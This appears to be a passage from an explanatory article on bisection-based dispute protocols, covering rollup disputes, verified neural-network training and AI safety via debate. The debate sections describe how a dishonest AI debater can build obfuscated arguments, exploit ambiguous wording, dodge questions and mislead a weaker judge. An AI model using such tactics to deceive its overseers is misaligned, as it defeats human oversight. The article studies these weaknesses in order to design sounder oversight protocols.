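Together the three stages take at most 26 + 19 + 23 = 68 halvings. Without the split into big and small steps, the list for a single block would contain 2^42 hashes and fill about 140 terabytes. (Arbitrum gives 4.35 terabytes, but that would leave only about one byte per hash.) For the final check, the smart contract executes one instruction of WebAssembly, a simple machine language into which the rollup's software is compiled. The protocol depends on the contract and the software always giving the same result, which Arbitrum lists as an assumption.

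The deposits discourage people from starting disputes just to cause delay. In an analysis of the protocol's economics, Arbitrum estimates that holding up all withdrawals for a week would cost users about $3.3 million in lost interest, at 5% a year on $3.4 billion. At the exchange rate in the same document, the first deposit of 3,600 ETH was worth about $9 million. Honest players get their deposits back and can pool money to fund them. In Arbitrum's model, attackers would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend, even if Ethereum's fees were very high. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH, then worth $2.56 billion.

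If nobody ever posts a false claim, the people who check claims earn nothing for their work, so they may stop checking. BoLD doesn't pay people to check. Arbitrum proposes paying a fee to participants who post claims, and suggests that later versions could reward people for proving that they are watching. In a debate between AI systems, the corresponding problem would be that Bob stops looking for errors because Alice has always been right.

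Cartesi's newer protocol also uses commitments to the whole history, but it runs a knockout tournament in which each round eliminates half of the claims. Alvarez and colleagues, who designed the competing system, BoLD, calculate that eight false claims could delay Cartesi for at least five weeks and BoLD for two, if a challenge period is a week. But Cartesi is cheaper to defend, because its honest players' fees grow with the logarithm of the number of false claims, while in BoLD they grow in proportion to that number.

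In April 2024, Alvarez and his co-authors wrote that they knew of no analysis establishing the security of the dispute protocol that the rollup Optimism had recently released. BoLD has such an analysis, but there is little public evidence of how it performs under attack. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays real disputes through all three stages, but these took place on a test network, where little was at stake.

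### Disputes about training a neural network

A company that rents computers to train a neural network can't easily tell whether the provider did the work. A cryptographic proof could show this, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation being proved. *Verde* instead uses refereed delegation with two or more providers. It searches for the training step and operation on which they disagree, but the states involved are much too large to send around.

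Even hashing the full training state takes time. On one Apple computer, it took about 2.5 seconds for a model with a billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with eight billion, too long to repeat at every step. The providers therefore save their state only N times during training and send the referee those N hashes. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and both providers rerun the stretch of training before it, again saving N states. They repeat this until the stretch is one step long. For a run of a million steps, N = 100 means three exchanges and N = 20 means five. With N = 100, the reruns add less than 1.1% to the providers' work, but the saved parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model fill a few terabytes. With N = 20, the reruns add less than 6% and the storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes. The team doesn't use halving because sending all the hashes at once is faster,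 since 100 of them take up only 3.2 kilobytes.

A single training step is still too much for the referee to repeat. It consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a fixed order. For each operation, both providers send a hash of its type, its place in the network, its inputs and its outputs, and the referee finds the first operation whose hashes differ. The hash of the training state is the root of a Merkle tree built from these hashes, so a provider can't describe a step one way in the first search and another way in the second.

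What the referee checks next depends on where the two entries differ:

- If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the client's description of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee asks them to show where it came from. It must come from the state at the start of the step or from an earlier operation, and they have already agreed on both.
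- If they disagree about an output, the referee carries out the operation.

Only the last case requires substantial computation, about a hundredth of the full training step. The referee can split the largest matrix multiplication further, into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes of memory.

If there are more than two providers, the referee compares them in pairs or in a tournament, and an honest provider wins every comparison. If all of them are dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining provider's false result. The published protocol has no clocks, so it has no rule for a provider that stops answering. The team also leaves open how to pay providers for taking part in disputes, and suggests BoLD as a model.

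A rollup's transactions give the same result on every computer, but two honest providers of neural-network training can get different hashes because their processors may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum in parentheses rounds to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

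The Verde team wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and RepOps computes different entries in parallel but adds the terms of each sum one after another. This makes less use of the processor. The table gives the extra time the team measured on Nvidia processors, compared with the standard software. The DistilBERT model has 66 million parameters, and the two Llama models have one billion and eight billion.

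| Model | Processor | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | T4, 16 GB | +74% | +258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | +84% | +312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | +218% | +374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | +58% | +67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | +98% | +126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two providers do the same job, so training takes between 3.3 and 9.5 times as much computation in total as one ordinary run in the four cases where the team trained a whole model. That is far less than a cryptographic proof requires. An earlier method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh slows training by only 20% to 40%. It calculates with extra digits, rounds the results and records the doubtful rounding decisions so that another provider can repeat them. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this record takes 18 megabytes per training step, and the method fails if an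 error grows large enough to reach the digits it keeps.

The measurements cover 32-bit arithmetic on a single processor, and none of the team's processors had enough memory to train the eight-billion-parameter model from scratch. Developers usually train large models in lower precision on many processors. RepOps would then also have to fix the order in which the processors combine their results, which it doesn't yet do.

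## Arguments in words instead of machine states

Irving and colleagues presented midpoint bisection as an example of a broader claim about arguments. Some arguments seem unavoidably long because each step builds on the one before. They wrote that such an argument becomes a shallow tree if a debater states the conclusion of its first half and the debaters then discuss only one of the halves. That conclusion is a configuration when the debate is about a simulation, but Alice would have to put it into words in a debate about physics, law or history.

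### What a midpoint in words has to do

In midpoint bisection, a configuration contains everything the rest of the run depends on, so the judge can rule on the second half without knowing the first. Each step also has only one correct configuration, which both debaters can compute, so Bob can tell whether Alice has named the right one.

The usual proof that no fraction squares to 2 shows what the first job requires. Suppose that a/b squares to 2, and that a and b have no common factor. Then a² = 2b², so a is even. Write a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is even too, which contradicts the assumption that a and b have no common factor. If Alice offers only "a is even" as her midpoint, the second half fails, because plenty of fractions have an even numerator. Her midpoint has to state that a² = 2b², that a and b have no common factor, and that a is even. The judge can then check the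 second half without the first half.

A mathematician can write such a list for any proof, although it grows with the number of earlier results that later steps use. For an ordinary argument, the list would also have to include background assumptions and the exact meanings of the words, which people rarely write down.

In *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues show that ambiguous wording can spoil even a count of primes. Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three of them are up to 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. Until she has to say which she means, she can use the first reading to defend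 her counts and the second to defend adding them.

Exact wording does not guarantee a single correct midpoint that both sides can compute. An argument for a conclusion F can pass through any true statement A that implies F, and Alice chooses A, as she chose her route through the jug puzzle. Her argument has two halves, A and "A implies F". If F is false, exactly one half is false, because an "if ... then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Bob therefore needs to know whether A is true to know which half to challenge. In a dispute about a machine, he can find out by running it, but in an argument Alice can choose an A whose truth neither of them knows.

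### Debates about physics problems

Barnes and her co-authors wanted rules under which people who know little physics could reliably get correct answers from people who know more. Two debaters who understood a problem argued before a judge who didn't, with one honestly defending the correct answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. The questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts, came from the book *Thinking Physics*. The team aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning.

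The first debates were free exchanges of statements of up to 350 characters. These did not work reliably, even with intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The honest debater often couldn't keep attention on the flaw in the dishonest argument. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one.

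The team then introduced a format closer to midpoint bisection:

1. Both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims, within a limit of 250 characters.
2. Each objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other concedes or contests each objection.
3. The next round is only about one contested objection. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, or when no contested objection remains, the judge decides the whole debate on the claim then in dispute.

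This format made it harder to change the subject, but it made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest debater. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The dishonest debater could use either meaning, depending on which part of the argument the honest debater attacked. The honest debater couldn't reliably explain this to the judge within the character limit.

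Barnes and colleagues compare arguing in words to a midpoint debate about a machine whose states are too large to write out. Alice can only describe a state, and many exact states fit her description. In the first round, Bob can still find the false half if the machine is reversible. Only one middle state follows from the start, only one leads to Alice's false end, and the two differ in at least one bit. Bob asks Alice for that bit and attacks the half that her answer makes false. In later rounds, the ends of the interval are also only descriptions, and exponentially many exact states may fit them, so Bob can no longer find the false half by asking a few questions.

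Cross-examination keeps a dishonest debater from choosing what an ambiguous term means after seeing the attack. The honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, taken from just after the statement, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument will be attacked, so it can't choose its answer to fit. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step to the water spilling over. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. People can't be copied, so the team had human debaters replay the debate from the earlier round whenever an answer surprised the other side. This depends on good faith.

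The team also needed a rule for arguments whose parts are all true but misleading together. In midpoint bisection, the whole is always true if both halves are, but in the physics debates true parts might not add up to a true whole. The team therefore added a question to every round: given these answers to the smaller questions, which answer to the main question is better? The honest debater could then dispute how the parts fit together.

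### Arguments whose error nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a problem that these rules did not solve, the obfuscated argument. Such an argument has a false conclusion and only a few flawed steps, but is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to find one. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are.

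The team had run into the problem in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, with Barnes playing both sides. She believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and its water would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was flawed but couldn't say which step was wrong.

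The honest debater here is like a Bob who has learned a machine's final state from a reliable source without running the machine. He has to guess which half is false at every midpoint, so he may have only a 1/T chance of winning, whereas a Bob who can rerun the machine always finds a false half. The perpetual-motion argument doesn't involve Alice's midpoints, so it doesn't help the honest debater judge them individually.

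Factoring gives a precise example of the difficulty. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A fast test proves that it is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that it has no factors other than 1 and itself. She chooses a number X and says that there is no such factor below X and none above it. If Bob could always tell which half of the claim was false, he could halve the range until he found a factor, in at most about 2,000 rounds. But nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers with an ordinary computer. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since the honest side could explain to the judge that testing for primality is much easier than factoring.

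They also show how to hide an error in a purely logical argument. To defend any statement X, Alice picks a statement B that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- B implies X.
- If B implies X, then X.

Suppose Alice defends a claim X by choosing a statement B and claiming both "if B is true, then X is true" and "if B is false, then X is true". If X is true, both claims are true. If X is false, the first claim is false when B is true, and the second is false when B is false. Alice then defends each claim in the same way, with a new B. After 20 levels she has about a million claims. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and Bob can find it only if he knows whether the B at each level is true.

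In physics debates, the dishonest debater makes claims that sound relevant and are substantial enough to support their answer. Each claim is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected so many useful false claims that the rest of the argument is easy.

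Counting can go wrong in the same way if the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate longer ones. Suppose they know the true total for a range containing 2^20 short ranges, and Alice claims a total that is eight too high. She adds half the excess to her estimate for each half of the range. Each further split halves the excess again, and Bob can't tell it from ordinary estimation error. When they reach a short range, her count for it is probably correct. If eight of the short ranges have wrong counts, Bob has about a 1 in 131,000 chance of reaching one by choosing halves at random.

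Barnes and Christiano thought it was possible to build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. They published trees of such arguments about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. For comparison, they partly expanded two honest arguments, each of which reached about 30 statements with less than half of its tree done. At the end points, the largest gap between the two debaters' probabilities was about 100% against 96%, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. The evidence that the errors are hard to find is informal. In the discussion under the post, a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find them, and the reply began, "Not systematically".

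In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is sound and the other says contains an error somewhere. Length alone doesn't show that an argument is dishonest, and an honest debater may also have to give reasons other than the ones that convinced them. For example, a physicist may trust a concept after years of using it, but a layperson would need each step spelled out.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, the class whose "yes" answers a fast randomised checker can verify from a written proof of polynomial length. The debaters could then write out the whole proof, so debate would not let the judge check exponentially large arguments, as originally hoped. Midpoint bisection has the same limit because Bob has to run the machine.

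### Testing whether Alice knows her own answers

One possible remedy is for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the kind of questions she has split her argument into. In the factoring example, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that Bob multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice about factors of the product. He knows the answer, so he can show that she is wrong if she says there are none. She must not be able to tell his number from the one in the debate, or she could answer honestly about his and keep lying about the other.

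Bob can't always prepare such a question. Suppose Alice's sub-claims are that certain strings have no extension whose hash starts with a long run of zeros. Bob would need to find such an extension himself, and a good hash function makes this hard. If the target could be any string, he could easily pick an extension, compute its hash and make that the target. A reader also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know", and Brown-Cohen and his co-authors had no formal way to count this against Alice.

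### Experiments with models

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, and the judge, a classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents chose which pixels to show but couldn't change them, so the experiment tested whether competing agents draw attention to useful evidence. It didn't test whether an agent can refute a false statement about the middle of an argument.

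*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites three later studies that used language models, from 2023 and 2024, as some evidence that debate helps certain limited judges check other models' output. It also cites DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model whose training resembles a debate because one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism. These studies measure how well judges or trained models perform. Testing whether models can find the first error in a long record by halving would show more directly whether they can play Bob's part.

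Computer code is a natural place to try debate in words. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, the writer traces the function's steps, and the reviewer points to one call to a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up. The debaters argue in words, but they can run the program to see who is right.

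### Letting Bob be unsure

Barnes and Christiano mentioned two kinds of argument that a judge could trust even if Bob searched for flaws at random. One is short enough for Bob to find a single flaw, and the other is so robust that its conclusion could be false only if it had many flaws. Two later protocols develop the idea of robustness.

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob no longer has to say which part is false. The debate goes as follows:

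1. Alice states an answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, taking into account the answers to the earlier ones.
4. Alice scores points if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his old one in the direction she said.
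5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

The points at stake grow at least fourfold in each round, so a late success outweighs earlier losses. Suppose Alice makes 1,000 sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, for which his probability is off by only 0.001, so she gains almost nothing. She can gain more only if she knows something that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

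The proof shows that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who does well against it on average and uses not much more computation than she does. It doesn't provide a practical way to find him, because the procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, and the bound on his size contains a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. Training would have to find a good Bob by other means. If n is the length of the question and the full argument has n^c steps, the gap between the payoffs for honest and dishonest answers is about 1/n, so about n debates, rather than n^c, can give a useful training signal.

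An honest Alice can rely on winning only if her argument is stable. This means that if the probabilities of all the sub-claims change by less than some ε, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than a fixed fraction of ε (one half in the main theorem). An argument that two thirds of 1,000 studies support a claim is easily stable enough. If each supporting study is only 90% likely to hold up, about 600 still will, so a majority will almost certainly still support the claim.

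Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe splitting a run into halves as the natural way to decompose a computation. However, the split is not stable by their definition. If both halves are certain, so is the whole, but if each is 90% likely, the whole is 81% likely. Lowering each half by 10 points lowers the whole by 19, when the theorem allows less than 5. For any ε below 1/2, lowering each half from certainty by ε lowers the whole by ε(2 − ε), which is more than ε.

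A dishonest Bob could use this against an honest Alice. He says her true claim about a million-step run is 81% likely, then gives each half 90%, each quarter about 95%, and so on. His probabilities are consistent in every round, and after 20 rounds he is wrong about the single remaining step by only 2 in 10 million. The judge finds the step correct, but Alice gains almost nothing.

An honest Alice can make her argument stable if she has many independent pieces of evidence for every human judgement in it and settles each judgement by majority vote. But the judge can't verify this independence by asking for more judgements. Ten newspaper reports that rely on the same press release look like ten pieces of evidence. If the judge wrongly treats them as independent, the voting version of the argument may give a different answer from the original.

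### Measuring how fragile an argument is

In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob can either show that Alice's argument depends too heavily on single sub-claims, in which case she loses immediately, or pick a sub-claim at random for further debate. Like the estimator, he doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false.

Both options use the same measure, the fractional block sensitivity ρ. Suppose Alice has answered every sub-claim. A group of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing all her answers in it would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive group add up to at least 1, and he keeps the total as small as possible. This smallest total is ρ. The rules set a limit on ρ in advance, and Alice loses if ρ exceeds it. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

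If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive group, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. The group has at least 1 of the total weight ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least ρ^-d, so he needs on the order of ρ^d debates to do so.

Under this definition, ρ is 2 for midpoint bisection because each half is a sensitive group by itself and so needs a weight of 1. With d = log₂ T levels, ρ^d is T, the same as for a Bob who tosses a coin. If the rules limit ρ to less than 2, Alice loses as soon as she names a midpoint, even a correct one.

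Splitting the run into more parts doesn't help. If Alice divides it into k parts that all have to be true, then ρ = k, there are log_k T levels, and the formula again gives T. ρ can be smaller if her conclusion needs only a majority of the parts. Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 parts support it. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong to reverse the majority, so Bob gives each a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says only 50 support it, one error is enough to reverse the majority, so ρ is 50. The table applies the formula to arguments with about a million statements at the bottom.

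| How the conclusion depends on its parts | Levels | Statements at the bottom | ρ | Cost, ρ^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves must be true | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| All 1,024 parts must be true | 2 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Majority of 99, Alice claims 50 | 3 | 970,299 | 50 | 125,000 |
| Majority of 99, Alice claims 66 | 3 | 970,299 | 3.9 | 59 |

According to the paper, the limit on ρ is natural, because people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. But some honest arguments have this form. A prosecution that has to prove five separate elements of a crime has ρ = 5, and a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters has the same structure as a machine run.

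Suppose the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. The paper proves that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any protocol that is right 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 · ρ^d questions, even when the whole tree of sub-claims is available. For a run of a million steps, each requiring a different judgement, this is about 800,000 questions. The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so it is consistent with the 2023 theorem, in which the judge asks the oracle only once and Bob predicts the other answers himself.

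Proofs such as the one that IP = PSPACE avoid this bound by using the computation's internal structure. According to the paper, doing the same for human judgement would essentially require someone to "read the code" that implements it.
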